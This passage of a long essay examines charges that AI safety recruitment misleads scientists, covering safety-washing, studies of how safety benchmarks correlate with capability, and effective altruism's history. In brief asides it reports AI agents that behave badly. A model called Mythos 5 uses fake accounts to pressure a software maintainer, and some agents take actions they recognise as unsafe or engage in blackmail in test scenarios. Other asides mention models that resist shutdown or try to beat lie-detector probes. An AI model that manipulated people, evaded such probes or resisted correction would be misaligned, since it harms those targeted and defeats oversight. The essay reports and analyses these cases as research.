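Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, describes the study in stronger terms than Ahmed usually does, telling Hendrix that it reveals a deliberate effort to change the course of science, with "a funnel that pulls scientists and policy-oriented folks into a very specific ideology". Such a funnel should produce believers, but Ahmed's interviews suggest that it often does not. She tells Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest, and that not all of them called themselves effective altruists or accepted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. She had also met people who wore the movement's branded clothing but said they just liked the community. Because Ahmed is a severe critic of the field, her account of its members' sincerity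 carries some weight.

Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing how a community works. A researcher can trace money from donor to professor, or catch people describing a project one way among themselves and another way to outsiders. But it is poor evidence of intent unless someone states that intent. A website that lists AI safety jobs looks the same whether the people who run it want to inform graduates or entrap them. Forums also give a skewed picture, because the most frequent posters are not necessarily the recruiters, and anyone posting publicly knows that recruits may be reading.

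*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed's observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims. This would probably help against groupthink, but it would do less to reveal hidden motives, since a recruit could inspect every dataset and still not know why a donor had paid for it.

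### Does talk of extinction distract?

In their 2025 paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp restate the claims about money and distraction with newer examples. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed to AI safety research. They also count the UK's Alignment Project among the signs that funders treat superintelligence as the most urgent question, and as evidence they quote the project's public warning about future systems. The quotation supports their claim about priorities, but it also shows that the project states its motives openly on its website.

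Loi and his co-authors also describe how money buys access. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that the funder had helped someone into a useful position, but not what Katz advised or that Heinrich would have acted differently without the advice.

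They argue, in part, that the distraction suits AI companies because fear of superintelligence does not threaten this year's profits, while accountability for environmental damage might. They add that research on existential risk can crowd out work on more immediate dangers, such as systems that manipulate their users' emotions. Their evidence is that the jobs Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising on one day in August 2025 included fewer research posts on societal impacts, but a single day's listings are thin evidence for a trend. They do not accuse anyone of misleading the scientists who take the jobs.

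Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find the two fields accusing each other about equally. Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever object to ethics work itself, but they are annoyed by the demand that they stop talking about their own concerns. However, he gives no systematic count, and a less flattering explanation for the pattern is that the better-funded side has less to complain about.

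Häggström also questions the assumption that the public has a fixed amount of attention for the social effects of AI, so that any attention safety gains must be taken from ethics. News about AI takeover might make people worry more about AI in general, which could bring ethics more attention than before. He treats this as an empirical question and cites two preliminary studies, one of them an experiment, which suggest that attention to safety does not distract from ethics.

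A person can rank extinction above present harms without dismissing those harms. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that the possibility of AI replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he said in the same sentence that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of leaving out that second part, the last 14 words of the sentence, when they quoted Hinton in a 2024 paper. If they did, their readers got a false impression of Hinton's view.

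Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, are much more sympathetic to the complaint about distraction. They are three university researchers and a Google vice-president, writing in the magazine Noema. They think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. To do without people, it would need a fully automated economy, from mines to data centres, and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step towards one. They argue that attention is limited, so making extinction a global priority would take some of it from surveillance, disinformation and AI's effects on workers.

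Yet they concede most of what a recruiter would want. They believe most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere, and they want some of the research to continue because it is useful now, including work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation that no engineer intended. Mythos 5's use of fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer would be a fair example. They add that dealing with the probable harms may also prevent the improbable one.

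Four people who reject the fear of human extinction nevertheless recommend something very like risk-agnostic framing. In their opinion, nobody needs to invoke extinction to motivate this work. A scientist who shared their views could take a grant from a donor who feared extinction, and each could know exactly what the other thought.

### When is a harm borrowed?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe how ethics and safety researchers can share conferences and committees while talking past each other. They warn that people in such settings may use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. The warning applies to both fields and does not single anyone out. They also object to critics who attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety, and think such attacks confuse and alienate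 newcomers.

Their wording suggests testing whether the borrower changes anything. If a funder's call for proposals mentions discrimination, but the reviewers give the subject no weight and none of the money goes to it, the mention was only for show. But if the neuroscientist's lie detector also catches false answers in a hospital, the recruiter who talked about hospitals was telling the truth, whatever other aims the recruiter had.

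Comparing publications cannot settle the matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This overlap may well reflect real common interests, but a safety researcher who mentioned fairness only to please a reviewer would add to it too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that different subfields often use the same terms with different motives and scope, so a listener can easily overestimate how much they agree.

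It is also debatable whether these harms belong to ethics researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine a simple definition on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. On that definition, a safety researcher who works on discrimination is working within their own field. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition fits poorly with some of the ways safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. If an organisation uses the broad definition in its promotional material, critics can reasonably ask whether it also uses that definition when it sets its budget.

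### Has anyone identified a misled scientist?

Ahmed comes closest, telling Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching and do research. The professors thought of the money as just a grant from somewhere, she says, and did not look into the ideological project behind it. She does not name or quote any of them, or claim that the fund misrepresented itself to them. By her description, they lacked information, and whether they had a grievance depends on whether they would have turned the money down had they known more. Some might have, but others probably would not have minded, since professors are often indifferent to where a grant comes from.

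When Ahmed first presented the study, Molly Crockett asked whether this community had a culture of disclosure like the one that governs research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed says that she and some of her colleagues have seen the opposite, in forum posts that recommend playing down a project's connection with effective altruism or not mentioning it. These posts are better evidence for the charge than funding data, because they show that some people wanted to withhold information. But that information was an affiliation, and a person can keep quiet about effective altruism while talking freely about extinction. Ahmed does not say how many such posts there were, who wrote them, or whether any recruiter followed the advice.

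Torres tells Hendrix that many people at the leading AI companies either reject the ideologies behind the companies or do not know how close they are to those ideologies. Torres gives the example of contacts at DeepMind who work on specific technical problems and are critical of the whole worldview. These contacts evidently know about the worldview, so they have not been fooled.

Torres and Metcalf do make one accusation of outright trickery, about the phrase "existential risk". Most people take it to mean the risk of everyone dying. According to Torres, some of the movement's thinkers would also count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity failed to become a superior, technologically enhanced species. They also use "humanity" to include those successors. A scientist who signed up to prevent extinction might then be helping to bring about a future without *Homo sapiens*. A recruiter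 who used the phrase in this sense while relying on the scientist to hear the ordinary one would be deceiving them.

The accusation needs evidence about particular recruiters, though, and some plainly mean "safety" in the ordinary sense. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument for AI safety but has lost enthusiasm for using it in public. He finds it simpler to make a more frightening argument, that AI may murder people and their loved ones within years. He is playing down one of his reasons, but he admits it in print.

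Häggström's testimony supports the critics on another point. He writes that safety researchers used to treat talk of slowing AI down as more or less taboo because they were afraid of sounding like Luddites. This changed only around 2022. A scientist who joined the field before then could have heard little about a policy that some colleagues privately favoured. The statistician whose results end up in a campaign to halt AI training would want to know about this silence. But keeping silent falls well short of planning to recruit people for one purpose and use them for another.

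None of these critics identifies a scientist whom a recruiter misled about the work or the reasons for it. The charge of bait-and-switch therefore rests mainly on inference from funding and affiliation, along with Ahmed's second-hand reports of professors who did not ask and forum users who preferred not to say. Ahmed draws on Mollie Gleiberman's distinction between the public face of effective altruism and its core, but leaves open how far people who join realise that the two differ.

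*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) helps explain why the inference seems so natural to the people who make it. It observes that disagreement about how likely rogue AI is contributes to disagreement about whether those who warn of it are acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will find it hard to believe that clever people are really worried about it, and will look for another reason for their warnings.

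Bristow and colleagues list several ways that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, such as making their products sound powerful, attracting investors, and helping them hire by making the work sound important and prestigious. But if concern about extinction attracts recruits, recruiters have less reason to hide it. Bristow and colleagues also argue that people don't fall into two opposed camps, since they combine views on AI in many ways. A researcher's affiliation is therefore a weak guide to their motives.

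One complaint collected from ethics researchers is closer to a real bait-and-switch: the fear of extinction helps recruit people for companies that are causing harm. A graduate who joined such a company to make AI safe, and whose managers then assigned them to make it sell, would have good grounds for the charge. However, the charge would be against the company, and the bait would be the fear of catastrophe.

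Ahmed proposes more disclosure, which seems right even if nobody has yet shown deliberate deception. She tells Overthink that the community's philanthropies have helped to create grant pools of about $20 million at the US National Science Foundation, where an applicant might notice only the government agency. Grant letters could include a sentence on who provided the money and why.

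## The charge of dilution and attempts to measure it

Some risk-focused researchers fear that scientists will take the field's name and money and then carry on with what they were doing before. This is nearly the opposite of the AI ethics researchers' worry that recruiters draw scientists into work on extinction risk under another name.

### How a label spreads

Dilution can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a funder announces a programme in "AI safety" and keeps the term broad to attract new people. Grants, jobs and workshop places now go to people whose work carries the label. A computer-vision researcher who has spent ten years teaching image classifiers to cope with blurred photographs therefore writes in the next application that a classifier that copes with blur is safer than one that doesn't. This is true, but the research stays the same. Marius Hobbhahn, who has discussed AI safety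 with many academics, reports that some relabel their topics in this way. Suppose a student new to AI safety then reads the resulting paper and dozens like it, and concludes that the field is about making classifiers cope with blurred photographs. When the student reviews grant applications ten years later, a proposal to study whether models resist being shut down seems eccentric.

A funder can interrupt this process by checking whether proposals are relevant, as AISI does. But the check works only if someone remembers what the work was supposed to be relevant to, and dilution makes that harder.

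Adam Scholl described the incentive in 2022 in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with risk-focused researchers. The title plays on "greenwashing", which means presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. Scholl's main example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warns that the source for this is a book hostile to the company. Greenwashing can still do some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save a little water, and some hoteliers who put them up probably care about the environment.

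Scholl expected people to exaggerate their contribution to alignment as the field attracted more money and attention, and thought some already did. A new company was training AI models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted to knowing only what was on the company's website.

People in AI ethics were apparently using the term "safety-washing" earlier than Scholl realised, several years before it caught on among those who feared extinction from AI. A commenter who had worked on AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing it often at the time, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, where Scholl's search would not have found it.

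Another commenter doubted that claims like the company's would fool an intelligent person who examined them, and expected them to work mainly on politicians, the public and AI researchers who wanted to ease their consciences. That is only partly reassuring about scientists from other fields, who are intelligent but may not know enough to examine the claims.

A third commenter had left a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament. In hindsight, they thought they had wanted to do something that looked like contributing to AI safety, and had only a strained account of how the work would lead to safe AI. Most of the people they spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes, and justified their jobs by indirect benefits such as gaining influence or building the field. This is one person's impression, but it is more credible because the commenter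 admits to the same mistake. Someone replied in defense of indirect routes, citing a billionaire who was then funding AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange, which later collapsed.

### Forms and names

In the comments, Hendrycks suggested a remedy called X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire he and his colleagues had devised for researchers to include in any paper that they claim reduces existential risk from AI. Researchers must explain their reasoning and give evidence that their work does more than advance AI capabilities. Hendrycks's group had started attaching the sheets to its own papers.

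Critics compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires that psychology undergraduates complete before running a study, with most students doing what they had always intended and adjusting their answers just before the deadline. The critics also objected to the example Hendrycks had linked to, a sheet attached to a paper on forecasting. The justification in that sheet was that better forecasts could inform political leaders and so help humanity cope with the turbulence AI might cause. One critic had worked full-time on AI forecasting for about two years and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter much for alignment. This critic thought one could argue just as abstractly that almost any AI paper reduced existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried that the sheets would mostly increase safety-washing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel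 pressure to claim that their work helped.

A colleague of Hendrycks conceded that people would exploit the sheets, but thought they were much more likely to exploit reputation, blog posts and vagueness. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and critics would have had no written argument to attack. Researchers also cannot change a written explanation to suit each audience. Those whose paper was mostly about capabilities would have to admit it or publish a contorted argument. The colleague agreed that it would be a bit worrying if every conference required the sheets, and suggested requiring them only for papers that sought safety funding or claimed to be about safety.

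This answers Habryka in the case of people who already make such claims. It works less well for the vision researcher, who had no interest in safety until there was money in it and would complete the form to get the grant. A sheet would help there only if reviewers read it sceptically and rejected weak arguments, as the colleague hoped they would. Neither side mentioned another advantage of the sheets, which is that a co-author from outside the field could read one and learn what the project's leaders thought the work was for. That would make it hard to recruit anyone under a false impression.

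Critch responded to the post with his usual advice to say "existential safety" or "x-safety" outright. This narrow label is more honest and might protect the field from dilution, since researchers who would readily call a classifier safer because it copes with blurred images would be rather embarrassed to say that it helps prevent human extinction. But the label could put off a neuroscientist who has no interest in extinction but could build an excellent lie detector. It also seems to leave out catastrophes that humanity would survive.

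### Testing the tests

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure part of the problem. Many of them worked at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, and the study was his idea. They use "safetywashing" more narrowly than Scholl, to mean presenting an improvement in general capability as progress in safety. They looked at benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If a model's score on a safety benchmark rises whenever its developer makes the model bigger, the developer can advertise every bigger model as safer.

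To measure general capability, the researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests, in subjects ranging from school mathematics to medicine, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its total on this combination. This score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the models' results, so a model that did well on one test generally did well on the others.

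Ren and colleagues next ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. They compared each ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that highly with the capability ranking is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They call any correlation below 40 per cent low.

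A high correlation suggests that scores will rise as models improve, even if nobody works on safety. A low one suggests that the benchmark measures something other than capability, though this might not be safety or even anything worth measuring. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse. These are some of the results Ren and colleagues obtained for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
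|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
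| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. Their clearest example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Amodei and colleagues' proposed speech recogniser is a calibration project. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy among language models, because it adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A developer could therefore improve the score without improving the model's calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent, so two teams working on calibration could get very different impressions of their progress depending on which measure they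 chose.

Ren and colleagues doubt that good advice on using benchmarks will prevent this. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions whose context leaves the answer open and another whose context settles it. The test's designers clearly presented the second set as a comparison for the first, and scores on the second set had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the second set as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues want developers of new safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with capability and, where possible, to design benchmarks that bigger models won't automatically do better on.

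The results are awkward for risk-focused researchers, who tend to blame dilution on newcomers. Alignment and scalable oversight, two of the field's original concerns, scored badly, while bias, a central subject of AI ethics, scored fairly well. Ren and colleagues note that scalable oversight was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted limited interest elsewhere. They also say that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Insiders can also relabel their work, perhaps more easily than newcomers because nobody asks them for an explanation.

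Ren and colleagues' verdict on scalable oversight seems too harsh, however. The designers of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, hoped researchers would use it to study how people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. The important result in such an experiment is how much the method helps the human supervisor. Ren and colleagues instead looked at the models' own GPQA scores, which had a 77.7 per cent correlation with capability. Better models would be expected to answer more science questions correctly, and this doesn't show that the oversight experiments measure only capability. But the criticism applies to anyone who reports a higher GPQA score as progress in oversight.

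More importantly, the study does not measure dilution as risk-focused researchers understand it. It can identify capability research presented as safety research, but not work that makes products safer and has no bearing on catastrophe. Such work could easily pass the test. Ren and colleagues also suggest that researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

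### What later audits found

*Frontier Lag* (2026) used the study as a model for auditing exaggerated or misplaced claims about what AI can do. The most direct follow-up on safety is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), by Wang, Han and colleagues. They ran four benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on its main measure. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

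They also found that the relation between capability and safety depended on the behaviour examined. Models that scored higher on a measure of general knowledge tended to do better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks in a sample of seven models disappeared in a sample of 18. Ren and colleagues' figures come from 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier, so some of them may have changed as well.

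*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes several preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, as Mythos 5 often did when AISI replayed its attack. This counts against the idea that greater capability automatically brings safety, at least for agents. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight safety benchmarks measured different abilities, so they are not interchangeable measures of a single property called safety.

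*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as fixed prompts that try to elicit toxic language. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour, a gap that probably matters more to people who fear catastrophe. The review also found that 79 per cent relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude reply and a deadly one as equal failures. A field whose researchers compete on such tests could become very good at preventing only the failures that people already understand. The review does not show that dilution caused this gap, since known failures are easier to test for whatever a researcher's motives.

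### Has the field broadened or split?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) also tried to map the field through its publications. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then added papers connected with 11 influential works, for a total of 2,783 candidates. They removed papers that had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow field, leaving 383. Of the eight types of risk in these papers, the most common was noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, a category that included work on systems that resist correction and the few papers that treated extinction directly as a problem.

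Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that most peer-reviewed work on AI safety continues ordinary engineering practice. In their view, presenting the field as a project about extinction could exclude capable researchers, mislead the public about its scope, and turn people who reject the forecasts against safety measures in general. But a critic of dilution could cite the same figures, because the field's most common topic is the one the vision researcher works on. The search also favoured this result, because the word "robust" appears throughout ordinary machine learning, while risk-focused researchers often publish on forums and as preprints. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search missed most of these. The study shows how much work could reasonably count as AI safety, but not that the field used to be narrower or that anyone relabelled anything.

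*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines how much AI safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609 of these used both safety and ethics keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within a single field. Of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent could be linked in five steps through shared co-authors, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels had been random.

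This is good evidence that the two groups keep apart socially, but the split is less dramatic than the headline figure suggests. By the study's keyword count, 51 per cent of these authors had published work that touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people hold the groups together, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the labels at random, however, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few academics have a great many co-authors.

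In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked how far AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with the other field's ideas. They had already compared the titles and abstracts of the same papers for shared concerns. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences, while some of the safety papers were preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper for how directly it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's framing.

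The researchers checked 272 of the model's judgements by hand. Their agreement with the model was moderate at first and became substantial after they read its explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is less reassuring than an independent check would be. "Disengaged" is also a strong word for a paper on defending image classifiers that has no reason to mention ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot distinguish such a refusal from cases where those tensions are irrelevant to the paper.

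About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 papers that connected the two fields did. Recruiters offer newcomers robustness partly because people with very different fears can work on it. Those people evidently do so without discussing their fears, at least in print, much as the judges in Sunstein's account can agree on a verdict without debating their theories. Someone could therefore spend years on robustness and learn little from the literature about why different colleagues care about it.

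The three studies are compatible. "AI safety" covers a wide range of technical work, and the people who do that work have little contact with AI ethics researchers. None of the studies shows dilution, which is a change over time. To detect it, someone would have to follow scientists who adopted the label and compare their work before and after.

### Product safety under another name

In 2026 some people argued that safety researchers can end up doing product safety while believing that they are reducing existential risk. This could happen to the lie-detector project. Suppose a software company adopts the neuroscientist's probe to catch false answers in a medical product. Every week doctors report false answers that the probe missed, but nobody complains about a deception that a future system might attempt. The team gradually adjusts the probe to catch honest mistakes, because those are what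 doctors report. The improvements are real, but the project's leader, who took it on out of fear of losing control of AI, may still be telling friends that the work might save the world.

The danger of self-deception falls mainly on people who fear catastrophe. The team's leader, who has a stronger motive to prevent one, is also more tempted to believe that whatever the team is doing must help. The neuroscientist who joined to make medical software reliable is doing that and knows it. Risk-agnostic framing may therefore produce some recruits whose work has no bearing on extinction, but it doesn't make them deceive themselves.

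Product safety and protection against catastrophe overlap. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project was both a fault in a commercial model and the kind of behaviour predicted by people worried about loss of control. The leader can also check whether the belief is justified. If the probe fails against a model trained to beat it, or stops working on a more capable model, the team has built a useful quality-control tool and should describe it as one.

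### The case for a broad field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the original purpose was too narrow, and they defend the broad definition of AI safety, which includes work against discrimination as much as work against extinction. They want a definition to explain why the field's typical projects belong together and to help reduce harm, and they think the broad one does both better than one limited to catastrophe.

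Their first argument is that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and does not depend on any particular fear. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for much the same reason: both were in their training data. A definition that put these two problems in separate fields would hide the connection. Many feared catastrophes also look like larger versions of familiar harms, as when disinformation grows until democratic politics collapses.

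Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe a kind of gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, but only one might add a paragraph about what it means for more powerful systems. Under the narrow definition, only that team has done AI safety research. The people who add the paragraph will mostly be those who already fear catastrophe. Habryka's objection to X-Risk Sheets also concerned the field rewarding such paragraphs, but he worried that outsiders would learn to write them, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that the field will ignore researchers who don't.

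They also turn the charge of safety-washing against the narrow definition. If "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, a company can talk about safety constantly while resisting regulation of the products it sells today. This is plausible, and it resembles the AI ethics researchers' complaint that fear of superintelligence costs companies nothing this year. But companies can exploit a broad definition too, by publishing their work on rude chatbots as proof that they take safety seriously. Any definition will exclude or include something that a determined publicist can use.

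Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that work on catastrophe would lose priority in a broader field. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. A field that judged projects on their merits would still put this work first if it reduced harm more than other work did. They suspect that it doesn't, and would accept its being ranked lower.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a broad field would prevent a lot of harm, but they assume that people in it would choose projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, which critics of dilution doubt. In practice, grants also go to work that is fashionable, easy to measure or well described. The vision researcher got the money by adding a true sentence to an application, and a broad definition makes such sentences easier to write. Someone who thinks extinction is likely would still have reason to protect a smaller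 field from this, even if that excluded good work on other harms, while someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would probably find the broad definition obviously right.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of the danger, and no definition will settle it. But a funder can limit the damage by stating what each fund is for, such as preventing loss of control, even if it welcomes work on every kind of harm as AI safety.

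In 2026 a forum commenter suggested dropping the common label and letting existing fields study AI on their own terms. Neuroscientists would study language models and publish in neuroscience journals, and economists would treat AI systems as a problem in incentives. Nobody would need to claim a connection with safety, so there would be nothing to relabel, and reviewers who knew the methods well could catch poor work. The drawback is that each field would pursue its own questions. Neuroscientists might spend ten years on how models represent grammar before anyone asked whether a lie detector would still work on a model that was trying to beat it. Someone who wanted that answer sooner would have to fund the research and decide what to tell the neuroscientists about the reason for it.

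## Case histories: effective altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and 80,000 Hours

Critics of alignment recruitment have not named a scientist whom a recruiter misled, but they can name organisations whose public aims differed from their leaders' priorities. Effective altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the careers service 80,000 Hours all attracted people by presenting a broad or familiar purpose, and AI later became prominent in each. Their members argue about strategy on public forums, so these cases are unusually well documented.

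### Effective altruism

Effective altruism grew out of GiveWell and Giving What We Can, two organisations that ranked charities by how many lives they saved or improved per dollar. Members of Giving What We Can pledged at least a tenth of their income to fighting poverty in developing countries. The movement's argument came from the philosopher Peter Singer, who reasoned that because almost anyone would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, distance should not excuse people from paying to save a child overseas. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, made a similar case in newspaper columns, talks and a popular book, *Doing Good Better* (2015). A student who discovered the movement in those years would mostly have heard about malaria nets and deworming pills.

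Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* that the movement addressed two audiences from the beginning. The public and new recruits heard about poverty, while core members discussed existential risk, especially from AI. She describes the second subject as "hidden in plain sight" on forums that few outsiders read, and does not claim that it was secret. Much of the vocabulary was the same for both audiences, but its meaning could differ. Impartiality in public meant caring as much about a child in a distant country as about one next door, while among core members it mainly meant caring as much about people who might live millions of years from now.

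Her paper is one chapter of a longer study. She analysed 4,836 texts from a collection of more than 12,000, including forum posts, archived web pages, grant databases and the blogs or websites of about 90 influential members. She interviewed nobody, because she expected members to be more candid with one another than with her. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which coordinates the movement, had advised members to consult it before giving interviews. The texts are good evidence of how leaders talked about publicity but poor evidence of how common any opinion was, because she prioritised posts by prominent members and posts about outreach. They also can't show what most recruits believed when they joined.

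Some of her findings are awkward for the movement. Toby Ord had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, while working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Beckstead, who later led the FTX Future Fund, helped found Giving What We Can's first American chapter in 2010 and talked to the press about poverty while writing a doctorate on the far future. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a forum that the project that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about "lives saved". A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right, and that the project should talk about lives saved in public, let "hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to x-risk later if an excellent opportunity arose.

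Others gave similar advice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the public face of effective altruism, because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that year that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Both wanted to play down the cause itself, while the posts Ahmed described were about playing down the movement.

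In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had a "funnel model" that showed a large audience at the top and a small core of committed people at the bottom, many of whom worked for the movement full-time. The movement's 2017 survey had found that newcomers were typically attracted by poverty relief and became more interested in AI with time and exposure. The funnel was therefore also a diagram of the route from poverty relief to AI, though CEA did not describe it that way. The shift toward AI would happen if recruiters were manipulating people, but also if the arguments about AI were persuasive and took a while to understand.

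The leaders' priorities became public gradually. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made AI safety a priority, and 80,000 Hours began ranking AI first among the world's biggest problems. From late 2017 to early 2021, according to a member who compiled examples of this kind, the movement's main website carried at least three articles on AI or the far future, one on animal welfare and none on global poverty. A newcomer who relied on the website then was more likely to underestimate the movement's work on poverty than its interest in AI. Yet many journalists and academics noticed the change only in 2022, when MacAskill published a book defending longtermism.

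Members had been arguing about the discrepancy for years. In *EA Has a Lying Problem*, Constantin (2017) thought the movement should be held to a high standard because it claimed to do good through evidence and explicit reasoning. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained the same year that people who donated only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples. An anonymous former employee of one of the movement's organisations reported hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty was just a way to attract newcomers. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, found the case for the far future sound but was uneasy that leaders' views differed so much from what outsiders were reading. With some exaggeration, he compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church.

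Other recruits had no complaint. One came for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept the arguments about existential risk, and "never felt duped or bait-and-switched", because openness to unfamiliar causes had been part of the appeal. By 2019 a guide for organisers warned that someone drawn in by concern about poverty might feel misled at an event devoted mostly to speculative research, and advised them to mention the less familiar causes too. Gleiberman treats this advice as a way to manage perceptions, which it partly was, but following it would also have made the introductions more accurate.

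### From two audiences to a plot

In April 2024, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, used this material to make a much blunter accusation. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she quotes Gleiberman and many of the same forum posts, then concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members.

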